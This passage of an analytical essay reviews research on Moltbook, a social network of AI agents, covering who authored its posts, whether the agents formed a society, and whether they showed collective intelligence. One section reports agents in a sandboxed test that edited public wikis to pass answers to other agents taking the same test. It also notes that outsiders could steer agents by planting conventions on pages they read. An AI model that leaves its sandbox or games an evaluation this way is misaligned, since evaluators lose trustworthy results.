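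A loss of novelty, or a change in who was using the site, could explain the fall in these subjects after the restart just as well as the idea that people had been keeping them going. Use of "my human" fell more steeply than talk of consciousness or Crustafarianism, yet Li attributes that phrase to the site's instructions. Promotional posts, which he associates strongly with human operators, rose from 20% of the total to 28%.

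Li also relies on how some of the posts read. He considers the first consciousness post, which discusses error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, too sophisticated for "an untrained system". But the models on Moltbook had been trained on enormous amounts of text, and they write such posts easily. The post appears to have come from an agent called Dominus. Lewis found that Dominus posted a 601-character comment that same night, 0.43 seconds after its previous one. This shows that the account was automated, although its owner could still have suggested the subject.

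Despite these objections, the regular end of Li's scale is fairly trustworthy, because few people would post at even intervals around the clock for days. It contains 1,510 accounts, which is a reasonable minimum for the number of automated accounts among those he could classify. The 54.8% at the other end includes people, bots that work in bursts, and probably many agents that looked irregular only because of the shutdown or the change of schedule, so it is not an estimate of how many accounts had a human behind them.

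Other evidence also suggests that software wrote much of the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the file that agents fetch at each heartbeat and added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while". Posts fell from about 33,900 a day to 17,600. A person typing posts by hand would have had no reason to read that file. However, the comparison covers only four days after the change, and the site had been unusually busy just before it, so the new wording may not explain the whole fall.

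The authorship of the most famous posts therefore varies. Stewart's evidence against the screenshots about private messaging is good. The evidence about Crustafarianism conflicts. Li thinks the founding post, which announces that "63 Prophet seats remain", reads like human comic writing, but the owner of the agent that founded the religion says, in a remark quoted by Alexander, that it happened "while I slept". The owner has an obvious interest in the better story, but language models can write absurd comedy too. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a passage from *MIT Technology Review* in which Cobus Greyling, of the AI company Kore.ai, says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". That is true of installing an agent and joining the site, but not of each post, since an agent on a timer can write one while its owner is asleep.

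### Why a model writes such posts unasked

Proof that an AI chose its own subject would not show that it meant what it wrote, or that the agents had developed the idea together. Newspapers made a similar mistake in 2017, when they reported that Facebook had shut down bots after the bots invented their own language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) revisits the episode with Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers involved.

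The bots were learning to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls. They learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries various actions and training strengthens those that help it reach a goal, in this case a good deal. The researchers had given the bots no incentive to stick to English, and the bots drifted into a shorthand in which "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, and a private shorthand was useless for that. They were not frightened, and they did not end the project.

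The shorthand was a real but modest case of emergent behaviour. Nobody had programmed it, and it arose because the bots were adapting to each other. Kahn mentions other experiments in which agents that had to cooperate also invented signals. On Moltbook, by contrast, the agents discussed secret languages in plain English, and their models had stopped learning before the agents joined the site, so no reward was training them to develop a private code. Kahn, much like Mollick, explains the posts by saying that a request for a private channel is a likely thing for a bot to write on a site like Reddit.

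The model receives the agent's character file and the other agents' posts, which together read as a text about an AI on a forum for AIs, and it produces a likely continuation. It has learned from science fiction in which AIs wonder whether they are conscious or plot against their makers, and from forum threads in which people complain about work and offer to continue a conversation in private. Batra suspects that the training text also includes press coverage of his 2017 experiment, which would make the Moltbook posts "an echo of an echo of an echo".

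Interaction between bots can then amplify the theme. Once one bot posts about consciousness, its post becomes part of the text the next model continues, which makes another post about consciousness more likely. Willison made a similar point to the *New York Times*, describing bots that egged one another on until they sounded like the computers in old science fiction. This group effect is weak, because the models would write about much the same things without it.

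Two observations support this account. Alexander had his own agent join Moltbook, and he reports in Astral Codex Ten that its comments were much like those of the other agents. This is only one agent, but Alexander knew what he had asked it to do, whereas most commentators didn't know what instructions lay behind the posts they were judging. *Welcome to Moltbook*, another LessWrong post, cites Krishnan Rohit's observation that the agents mostly repeat what language models say whenever they are free to choose. It also reports that two copies of Claude left to talk to each other drift towards "cosmic bliss", so models evidently can turn to grand themes without a society of agents.

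Imitation also explains some odd mistakes. One agent thanked another for a tip and wrote that it "used to spend weeks debating" the right software design. Alexander was briefly impressed, then realized that no agent of the time could have spent weeks on such a question. The detail makes sense as an imitation of what human programmers often write.

Lewis offers a partly different explanation for the agents' reflective tone. The agents tended to muse about themselves, while people who discuss philosophy online mostly argue, and Lewis attributes this difference largely to OpenClaw's template files. The standard SOUL.md includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone", and the standard IDENTITY.md describes itself as the start of "figuring out who you are". Moltbook's instructions also suggested starting a discussion about life as an agent. The two explanations are compatible,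 because the files could prompt the subject and the training text could supply material. "Unprompted" is therefore rarely quite the right word, since an agent whose owner had typed nothing could still be answering an invitation, written by OpenClaw's developers or Moltbook's, to reflect on what it was.

The agents could still do harm, because they can run commands and use their owners' files. Kahn points out that it may therefore matter little whether they are copying a plot or really plotting. Alexander proposes judging the posts by their causes and effects instead. If an agent writes that it hates working on a cryptocurrency site, one can check whether it has such a job and whether it avoids similar work when next given the choice. An imitation counts as real under this test if it changes what the agent does elsewhere. Alexander found few clear cases in the first weekend, and observed that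 the agents were much better at starting things than at continuing them.

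## Whether Moltbook's agents formed a society

Even if agents had written every post on Moltbook without prompting from their owners, they could have been reacting to the same things without interacting with each other. In a society, members answer one another, some deal repeatedly with the same partners, what one member does affects what others do later, and members follow norms and hold others to them. Researchers have tested Moltbook for all of these features. Most of the results are negative, but several of the tests are weaker than they look.

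### Who answered whom

Holtz asked whether the activity on Moltbook in its first three and a half days was social or only looked that way. He collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments, then measured how the comments were arranged and who had replied to whom. In an invented thread that illustrates what he counted, Agent A writes a post and four comments follow.

| Comment | Written by | In reply to | Depth |
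|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A's post | 1 |
| 2 | C | A's post | 1 |
| 3 | D, in the same words as C | A's post | 1 |
| 4 | A | Comment 1 | 2 |

A comment's depth is its number of steps from the post, and the mean depth here is 1.25. Three of the four comments (75%) have no reply. The thread creates four one-way links (B to A, C to A, D to A and A to B). A and B link to each other, so two of the four links are reciprocated and the reciprocity is 0.5. Comment 3 is an exact duplicate.

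Moltbook's agents rarely conversed. The mean comment depth was 1.07, so only about seven comments in a hundred answered another comment, and 93.5% of comments had no reply. Reciprocity was 0.197, compared with 0.30 to 0.70 on some human networks. Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of all messages, and one text appeared 2,623 times. No thread went deeper than five levels, whereas active Reddit threads often reach ten or more.

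Using 40 days of data, Zerhoudi and colleagues found even less exchange. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment had a reply, and 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads. Zerhoudi and colleagues put reciprocity at 3.3%. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 1% for the first twelve days.

The three reciprocity figures differ partly because they count different things. Price and colleagues could retrieve only comments made directly on posts, so in the invented thread they would have missed comment 4 and measured a reciprocity of zero instead of 0.5. Zerhoudi and colleagues retrieved only some of the deeper comments. Spam also lowers the figure, because an account that comments on thousands of strangers' posts creates thousands of links that nobody returns. The human figures are not closely comparable either. The 22% that Zerhoudi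 and colleagues cite for Twitter is based on accounts that follow each other, and a follow stays in place until someone cancels it, whereas every link on Moltbook required a comment. Holtz's 0.197 is the most informative of the three because it includes replies to comments. Agents returned about one link in five during the opening days, which is a low rate.

The flatness of the threads needs a similar qualification, because most threads were too small to develop. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% of threads with at least 25 comments were completely flat. Agents in these busier threads did reply to each other, but seldom for long. The deepest comment was typically at level three, and longer threads were wider but hardly deeper.

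Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that the comments had almost nothing to do with the posts above them, since the two shared only 3.2% of their vocabulary. This measure divides the number of words that appear in both texts by the number of different words in the two together. A comment with 20 different words, five of which appear in a post with 140, would score 5/155, or 3.2%, and could still be relevant. Their own topic labels suggest that many comments were. About 62% of the comments on technology appeared under posts on technology, although technology made up only about 21% of the labelled material. Their software found disagreement in only 0.01% of the pairs of messages it compared, which is better evidence that something was missing.

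Lasting relationships were even rarer, because few accounts stayed active long enough to form any. Price and colleagues found that the median time between an account's first and last recorded action was 2.48 minutes, and that 46% of accounts acted only once. One exception was the agent eudaemon_0, which campaigned for encrypted messaging. In those twelve days, it received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401.

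### What the shape of the network shows

Some of Holtz's results look more like social life. Over 97% of the agents belonged to a single connected network, and the average chain of links between two of them was 2.91 steps, slightly shorter than on Facebook in the early 2010s. Holtz points out that short paths also occur in many networks that are not social, and the invented thread shows how easily they arise. C and D never exchanged a word, but they are two steps apart because both commented on A's post. The average distance across all six pairs of agents in the thread is 1.5. A bot that comments on everything will likewise put all the agents it replies to within two steps of each other.

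He also found that a small minority of agents wrote most of the posts and comments. Human communities show the same imbalance, but unconnected programs would too if a few owners set theirs to run every minute and the rest lost interest.

In *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026) studied what held the network together by linking 39,924 accounts through 1.54 million comments. Almost all the accounts (99.9%) were connected when links counted in both directions, but only 33.5% could all reach one another when links ran only from commenter to author. When the researchers deleted a fifth of the accounts at random, 78% of the connected network remained, close to the 80% that would remain if no other accounts were cut off. When they instead deleted the fifth that had commented on the most other accounts, only 15% remained.

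Sodano and colleagues suggest that agents may spontaneously form centralized hierarchies, and note that many human networks also depend on a few hubs. Spam explains the result at least as well. The median account in their data wrote one comment, while the busiest wrote 120,969. When accounts like that disappear, many posts lose their only comments, and the posts' authors drop out of the network because they often had few other connections.

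### Whether agents influenced each other

Sociologists call the process by which a group shapes its members "socialization". Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, define the AI version as a change in an agent's behaviour that comes from sustained interaction with other agents, and not from the agent's own drift or from outside events. (The Li who studied posting times was not involved.) They used 290,251 posts from the site's first twelve days, and software that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists then shows how far apart two posts are in meaning. They ran three main tests on individual agents:

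- **Drift.** They compared the earlier and later halves of each agent's posts. Most agents changed only modestly, and in unrelated directions. They were as likely to move away from the site's average as towards it.
- **Feedback.** They took successive batches of ten posts and asked whether each batch was closer than the last to the agent's best-scoring posts and further from its worst-scoring ones. Suppose the distance to the best falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the distance to the worst rises from 0.30 to 0.36. The agent's "net progress" is then 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11. The real values centred on zero, and looked almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random.
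- **Interaction.** They compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer in meaning to the post it had commented on, and a random post from the same day gave much the same result.

This is the most direct evidence that the agents did not change one another. It is also an expected result, since an agent could remember a lesson between visits only through its saved notes. But the tests cover unusually active agents. The interaction test requires 40 posts, and 95% of accounts in Sodano and colleagues' data had 21 or fewer. Accounts that post so much in twelve days probably include many whose owners set them up to repeat themselves. Li and colleagues also did not run the tests on people. Someone who comments on a Reddit thread about tax may not write any closer to that topic in their next twenty posts,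 but they are still part of human society.

Li and colleagues also looked for lasting leaders. They ranked the accounts each day by a score that rises when an account gets comments from accounts that themselves get many. They counted every account above the largest gap between neighbouring scores as a leader. They never found more than nine, but this method nearly always finds few leaders when scores are very unequal, because the largest gap is then close to the top. The more important finding is that the leaders changed from day to day. The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Thirty got no comments, and only one got valid recommendations. The lack of comments is weak evidence of a fragmented society, because Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of all posts on the site got none.

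According to *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), agents prefer to follow accounts with high karma, the site's running total of votes, and have thereby built their own reputation system. Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation (0.001) between karma and followers. A few accounts with enormous karma and very few posts could be masking a relationship among the rest. But even a strong correlation would not show that agents had judged anyone reliable, because the site can rank posts by score, which makes popular accounts more visible.

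### Warnings and norms

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, offer the main evidence that the agents enforced norms. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments, and called a post "action-inducing" if it contained any of a list of expressions such as "run", "should" or "how to". 18.4% of posts did. They counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained a phrase such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this". Such comments made up a larger share of replies to action-inducing posts than to other posts. Insults were rare in replies to both kinds of post. Manik and Wang see this as a rudimentary form of social regulation without human oversight.

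Manik and Wang found that cautionary words are more common under posts that contain instructions. A keyword search cannot distinguish a comment that uses "risky" to warn the author from one that uses it to agree with the author's own warning. The cues used to identify instructions also include the word "do", which long posts are likely to contain whatever their subject, and long posts give commenters more to be cautious about. Even if most of these comments were real warnings, each agent would probably have given the same warning in a private chat, because AI companies train their models to warn users about dangerous instructions. Evidence of a norm would be agents behaving differently after a warning, or newcomers starting to give warnings after seeing others do so. Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents carried out the instructions.

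Downvoting was a more direct way to penalize bad posts, but agents rarely did it. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Agents could conceivably have enforced norms through written criticism instead, but that criticism had no visible consequences for its targets.

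The clearest cases of agents conforming followed changes to the site's own files. On 14 February the operators added an instruction not to promote cryptocurrency in the general forum, and the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%. The agents were obeying the site rather than following a norm they had developed.

Zerhoudi and colleagues think the instructions also explain much of what was missing. Until the rewrite of about 1 March, the heartbeat file did not tell agents to look for replies to their own posts. The new version made this the top priority. Yet agents took part in 12.7% of the threads they started over the next four days, compared with 13.1% before. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the change needed more time, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the new line against needless posting took effect almost at once. Missing instructions may partly explain why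 agents seldom returned to their own threads, but this experiment does not show it.

### Patterns shared with human communities

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia provide the strongest evidence that Moltbook resembled human communities. They followed the site for more than eight months, until 6 October, and collected 19.6 million comments. They removed posts that spam bots had flooded, which were 0.8% of the posts but held about half of the comments. Among the rest, a few posts attracted huge discussions and most attracted very little, as on Reddit. A ten-hour-old post also gained comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post, much as earlier research had found for Twitter.

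Voting, however, differed from Reddit, where a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes. On Moltbook, ten times the comments went with only about 6.2 times the upvotes (average upvotes grew in proportion to the number of comments raised to the power 0.79). The researchers still found the difference after allowing for downvotes, the age of the post and the author's standing, and they have no explanation for it. *MoltNet* (2026) likewise reports a mixture of human-like and unfamiliar patterns, including in motivation and emotional contagion.

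These findings are evidence about how attention spreads over a site, but they don't establish that the agents had relationships or norms. Moltbook copied Reddit's design, and a feed that keeps putting new posts above old ones will make comments tail off whether people or scripts are reading it. The similarities do suggest that some patterns people take as signs of human social behaviour may owe more to the website's layout.

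### Two earlier artificial societies

Researchers had built societies of agents before Moltbook, and had supplied much more to the agents than Moltbook's designers did. In *Generative Agents*, Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents in a simulated town resembling *The Sims*. They gave each agent a complete written record of its experiences, a procedure for condensing these memories into general conclusions, and another for retrieving them when making plans. The agents cooked breakfast, went to work and talked to their neighbours. In the best-known episode, the researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party, and other agents passed on the invitations and turned up. The spread of the invitations was emergent, since nobody scripted it, but the town, the memories and the wish for a party all came from the researchers. Park and colleagues claimed that the behaviour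 was "believable", a standard for game characters that Moltbook easily met in its first weekend.

The AI company Altera tried the idea on a larger scale in *Project Sid* (2024), running from 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the game *Minecraft*. Its software let agents interact with people and each other in real time while keeping their various outputs consistent. Altera reported that agents took on specialized roles without being told to, followed and changed collective rules, and spread a religion. The religion was Pastafarianism, a parody that people had already invented, and the experimenters chose the first priests. Altera also based its tests of progress on human history, so it was more likely to notice developments that resembled human ones.

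Moltbook's agents had no town, trades or common project. Zerhoudi and colleagues think this explains why these agents did so much less together than the agents in simulations. They also say Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory, which is wrong for OpenClaw agents because they keep notes in files. Li and colleagues wrongly list the simulated agents of the 25-agent town as having no memory of their own. The more important difference is probably that the simulated agents had reasons to deal with each other.

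### Agents that cooperated without meeting

In June 2026 a group of agents had a reason to cooperate, although nobody had planned for them to do so. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) examines what happened. OpenAI was testing agents on timed questions that required figures from public statistics websites. Each agent worked for about an hour in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and kept no memory afterwards. The agents found they could edit some small German wikis from inside the sandbox, and began to leave questions and answers there for other agents taking the same test.

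By the measures that researchers used on Moltbook, this would hardly count as a society. Most of the agents never overlapped in time, and authors soon vanished for good. Yet they shared a vocabulary and a way of naming themselves. De Marzo and colleagues analysed 1,201 usernames that had written on test pages, and found that agents tended to choose a page, a name or a wording about as often as it appeared in what they could see. Some wrote "R4" for the fourth round of a test, for example, and others wrote "#4". The chance that an agent wrote "R4" was approximately

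*a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *s*,

where *s* is the share of "R4" among the uses already on the page, *a* is the chance of writing "R4" after seeing only "#4", and *b* is the chance of the reverse. If *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.04 and 80% of the uses on the page are "R4", the chance is 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.78. Pages therefore tended to be consistent within themselves but different from one another. When the page and the latest edits elsewhere favoured different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

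A similar rule reproduced how agents crowded onto a few pages. In a simulation, each newcomer either created a page or picked one at random from the last 100 edits. About 8.4% of the simulated pages attracted at least ten agents, compared with 9.7% of the real ones. Each edit to a page made the next agent more likely to find it, so a few pages became very busy without any agent preferring them. Unequal popularity on Moltbook could arise in the same way.

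Copying may explain somewhat less than De Marzo and colleagues suggest. They say that the fashionable parts of usernames had nothing special about them except that somebody had used them first, but one of these was "OECD", an organization whose statistics appeared in the test. Agents working on the same questions might have chosen it independently. Independent choice is a less likely explanation for "R4" and "#4", which mean the same thing.

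The wiki shows that agents can share conventions without lasting relationships, because the conventions are on the page and each newcomer picks them up by reading. The tests on Moltbook could have missed this kind of influence. Li and colleagues checked whether an agent's later posts became more similar to something it had commented on, but not whether the comment itself copied the wording around it. Holtz also allows that agents may have a different kind of social life from people. But nobody has yet shown that such influence on Moltbook did anything comparable to the sharing of answers on the wiki.

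Conventions of this kind are also easy to manipulate. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an outsider could steer such a group without access to the models, just by writing first on a page that later agents will read. No older members would be around to remember that things had been done differently.

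## Whether many agents together were more intelligent than one

Moltbook's agents could have been collectively intelligent without forming a society. Buyers and sellers who never speak can arrive at a sensible price, and the agents on the German wikis helped strangers they would never meet. The claim that a group of agents can do more than its most capable member therefore needs its own evidence, separate from evidence about whether the agents formed a society.

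### The argument for a social explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, all from a Google research team, make the best case for the claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026). They reject the idea of a single machine that improves itself until it far surpasses everyone else, and argue that earlier leaps in intelligence were social. Among primates, intelligence grew with group size, not with the difficulty of the habitat. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored knowledge outside people's heads, so a Sumerian scribe could run a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy.

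They think that system was more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next such system to consist of people and billions of agents, which will copy themselves, divide up tasks and recombine the results. They call each of these leaps an "intelligence explosion", by which they mean a gain from new forms of cooperation. Good used the term for machines designing better machines.

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also have experimental evidence from a study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the steps resembled an argument between people with different points of view, although the training for such models rewards only correct answers. When the researchers amplified this conversational style, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. The result is a good reason to think that debate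 improves reasoning, but it gives little reason to think that debate needs many agents, because a single model wrote all sides.

The historical argument provides little evidence about Moltbook, because each of the human leaps depended on some way of organizing people. Evans and colleagues accept this, and write that agents will need their own equivalents of courtrooms and markets, with defined roles and rules. They describe Moltbook and OpenClaw only as "embryonic glimpses" of what they expect. Their theory predicts great capability only for well-organized groups of agents, so a poor result on Moltbook would not refute it.

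The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already named this kind of system a "collective superintelligence" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It consists of many smaller minds and is best at tasks whose parts different members can work on at the same time. Bostrom distinguishes it from a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does, only much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which can do things that human minds in practice cannot. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes all three forms.

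According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom's definition requires a collective superintelligence to vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Companies and scientific fields are cognitive systems too, so a group of agents would have to far outperform them as well as the cleverest individual.

Adding members may not be enough to make a group more intelligent than one agent. The guide points out that ten people looking for a fact online would find it only a little sooner than one person, while someone thinking ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. In the discussion under the guide, one reader estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organization. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the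 easy discoveries. On either explanation, progress grew far less than the number of scientists did.

### What a group has to do

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, turned collective intelligence into a condition that one can check on Moltbook. (The team includes all three authors of the socialization study.) Let *f*ᵢ(*x*) be the result that agent *i* achieves alone on problem *x*, and let *g* be the result that the group achieves when its *n* members interact in some way, *I*. The group is collectively intelligent if

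*g*(*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ, *I*) > max *f*ᵢ(*x*),

which means that the group's result is better than its best member's.

Suppose a million copies of a model answer the same question without reading each other's answers, and nothing combines the results. Whichever answer we take as the group's, it cannot be better than the best of the million, so the condition fails.

A rule for combining answers can make a group of copies more or less accurate than one copy, even if the copies never read each other's answers. If a question has two possible answers, each copy is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among five copies is right about 68% of the time. If each copy is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than one copy. If the copies all make the same mistakes, the vote is no more accurate than one copy. Upvotes could in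 principle combine answers on Moltbook, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received none.

Reading each other's work helps agents most when they know different things. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that if agents' private evidence adds nothing to what they all share, no discussion among them can add information about the answer. Discussion may still help them reason better from the evidence they have, but so might letting one agent think for longer. When agents have different information, they can together work out something that none of them knows. For example, if three agents each see the result of a different coin toss, any one or two of them can only guess whether the total number of heads is odd, but all three together can work it out.

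When there are many questions, "best member" can mean either the agent with the highest overall score or whichever agent is right on each question. The second standard is much harder to beat, because the group would have to solve problems that none of its members can solve alone.

### The Superminds Test

Li and colleagues put their own agents on Moltbook, disguised as ordinary ones. Each of these agents posted a task, and the researchers watched what the other agents did with it. The test had three tiers, and each lower tier was meant to check an ability that the tier above it required.

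| Tier | Task | Posts | Posts that drew outside comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: joint reasoning | Answer an expert-level exam question | 2,158 | 35 | 3 threads reached the right answer |
| II: information synthesis | Solve a school maths problem whose facts are scattered across comments | 103 | 10 | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| III: basic interaction | Post the next number in a sequence | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 comments were right |

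**Tier I** used the text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. A language model judged whether any single comment gave the right answer and whether the thread as a whole reached it. The threads solved only 0.14% of the questions. Working alone, GPT-5.2 solved 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 15.7%. Almost all of this gap arose because 98.4% of the questions drew no comment, and unanswered questions counted as wrong.

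The comparison is fairer on the 35 questions that did draw comments. The threads solved three of them (8.6%), while GPT-5.2 solved five (14.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved seven (20.0%). The difference from GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, and when Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the same 35 questions for another part of the study, the model got three right, as the threads had.

However, the researchers switched off reasoning in both models for the main comparison, which probably made the models look weaker than they were. Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested only in the other part of the study, answered 15 of the 35. The threads clearly did worse than a good single model.

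Li and colleagues also checked whether the discussions contained useful hints. They removed the comments that gave an answer, showed the rest to nine models, and compared each model's scores with and without the discussion. They report that the discussions helped four models and hurt four, but their own figures show three helped, five hurt and one unchanged. Across all nine models, correct answers fell from 57 to 54 out of 315, so the discussions made almost no difference.

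One comment helped GPT-5.1 correct its answer to a geometry question by explaining how squaring coordinates distorts a shape. Of the 111 comments on these threads, about three-quarters were superficial or irrelevant, and only four contained correct reasoning.

**Tier II** problems were easy, but solving them still required reading the comments. In one problem, the task in the post was to find a basketball player's total score over four years. In separate comments, the researchers' agents said that she had played for four years, played 40 games a year, and scored 21 points a game. The answer is 4 × 40 × 21, or 3,360.

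Other agents did not comment on 93 of the 103 problems. They left 17 comments on the other ten. Twelve of these comments attempted a solution, and 11 of those were correct. The agents that tried could evidently read a thread and combine the facts in it. But this is not yet collective intelligence, because the researchers had supplied all the facts and a single agent could do the whole calculation.

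The **Tier III** task was only to give the next number in a sequence, such as 6 after 3 when counting in threes. Thirty-five of the 50 threads got no reply. The other 15 got 17 comments, of which six were correct, ten were off-topic or spam, and one was in the wrong format.

On the counting threads, 35% of the comments were correct, against 65% on the maths problems. If counting were a simpler version of the skill tested in Tier II, the agents should have done better at it. Spam bots may have found the counting threads more often, or an agent may have had more reason to solve a problem than to type a number. In either case, failure at counting does not show that the agents could not do anything harder.

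### Why almost nobody answered

An agent's failure to reply does not show what it could have done. Li and colleagues largely accept this, and blame sparse interaction rather than a lack of individual ability. But they also conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence, and whether the agents saw the questions matters to that conclusion. Their paper, dated 27 April, gives neither the dates of the posts nor the number of agents that viewed them.

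Moltbook was busier at first. Holtz found that 94.6% of posts in its first three and a half days drew at least one comment. But the typical first comment arrived within 24 seconds, and many messages were exact duplicates, so some of the comments came from bots that replied to whatever appeared.

*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the average number of comments per post then fell from 31.7 to 8.3 to 1.7 in under two weeks, and attributes this to agents returning to their main jobs as the novelty wore off. Moltbook's operators probably contributed to the decline. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that after the operators shortened the heartbeat on 5 February, posts increased faster than comments, and the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%. Three days later the operators limited new accounts to 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and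 the average new agent's posts and comments on its first day dropped from about 33 to 4.

Activity on the site fell sharply but did not stop. Daily comments peaked at 4.4 million on 5 February, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), and half of the comments from the first 60 days had appeared by the ninth day. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the number of agents active each week fell from a peak of about 124,000 to less than a tenth of that. By October the site still had roughly 10,000 new posts and several tens of thousands of new comments a day.

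A general decline therefore cannot easily explain why so few exam questions drew comments. At the 32.0% rate of early February, about 690 of them would have drawn at least one comment, but only 35 did. The counting threads drew comments at nearly that rate (30%), so the researchers' agents were visible at least some of the time.

Many of the exam questions might still have been hard to find. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that an author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post got a comment, and that newcomers with no karma went largely unnoticed. From 25 February, an agent also had to solve a maths puzzle before its post became public, and 66.8% of the following week's posts remained pending. If the same proportion of the exam questions had stayed hidden, the 35 with comments would be about 5% of the visible ones, still far below 32%, so the puzzle would explain only part of the lack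 of comments.

The agents may also have had no reason to answer. Their instructions were to take part in a community, not to sit an exam, and people who came across 2,158 exam questions on a forum would ignore most of them too. Li and colleagues had no human forum for comparison. They found shallow threads and mostly generic replies on ordinary Moltbook posts, but this does not show that agents ignored those posts as often as they ignored the exam questions.

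The singularity claim depends on Moltbook's agents having spontaneously pooled their abilities, and the test is good evidence that they did not. The test doesn't show how well the agents would have done if someone had given them a shared task.

### Teams with a task in common

Researchers have often given agents shared tasks, usually in small teams. In a typical "debate", several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. This takes far more computing than a single answer, so a fair test has to give the single agent the same amount. Researchers usually measure computing in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

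Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how quickly the cost rises. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds, and each reads only the others' latest messages, the debate costs as much as

*KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

separate answers, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. The first term counts the answers, and the second is the cost of reading what the others wrote. With five agents, three rounds and *r* at 0.2, the total is 15 + 8, or 23. Comparing the debate with one answer would give the team 23 times the resources.

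He then re-examined nine published studies. In 474 comparisons, the single model could either answer several times and combine the answers, or work under a limit that also applied to the team. The team did no better than the single model in 74% of them, and its accuracy was 4.2 percentage points lower on average. In one of the nine studies, whether debate appeared to help depended on what it was compared with. Averaged over 14 pairings of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%. A simple vote on the five agents' first answers, taken before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time, so the gain came from having five answers, and the debate lost part of it.

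Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found something similar in his own experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Five copies debating for three rounds did about as well as a vote among 16 separate answers (56.7% against 58.1%), but used 40% more tokens. The debaters were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five copies that answered separately. Agents that read each other's answers can converge on the same mistake, which removes the independence that makes voting work.

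These averages do not describe all research on agent teams. Six of the nine studies set out to scrutinize such teams, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi does not treat the nine as a representative sample. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), one of the nine, supports something closer to a tie than its title suggests. It gave the single agent and the team the same number of tokens for intermediate reasoning, and in his re-analysis the single agent led by an average of only 0.7 percentage points.

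Teams should do better when their members have different strengths. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four different models, which discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on each 100-question test.

| Test | Best single model | Team without help | Team told who the expert was | At least one member right |
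|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 86.5 | 86 | 86 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 78 | 76 | 83 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 52 | 51 | 60 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29 | 28 | 36 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 73.5 | 63 | 75 | 79.0 |

Without help, the teams scored below their best member on all five tests, though only the difference in mathematics is large. Pappu and colleagues report much larger shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% because they compare the unaided teams with an ideal team, shown in the last column, that always follows whichever member is right. Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but they still fell short of the ideal team, and by that standard the paper is correct that they failed "even when told who the expert is". Part of their improvement came from outside the team, because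 the researchers had told them which model was strongest on each question.

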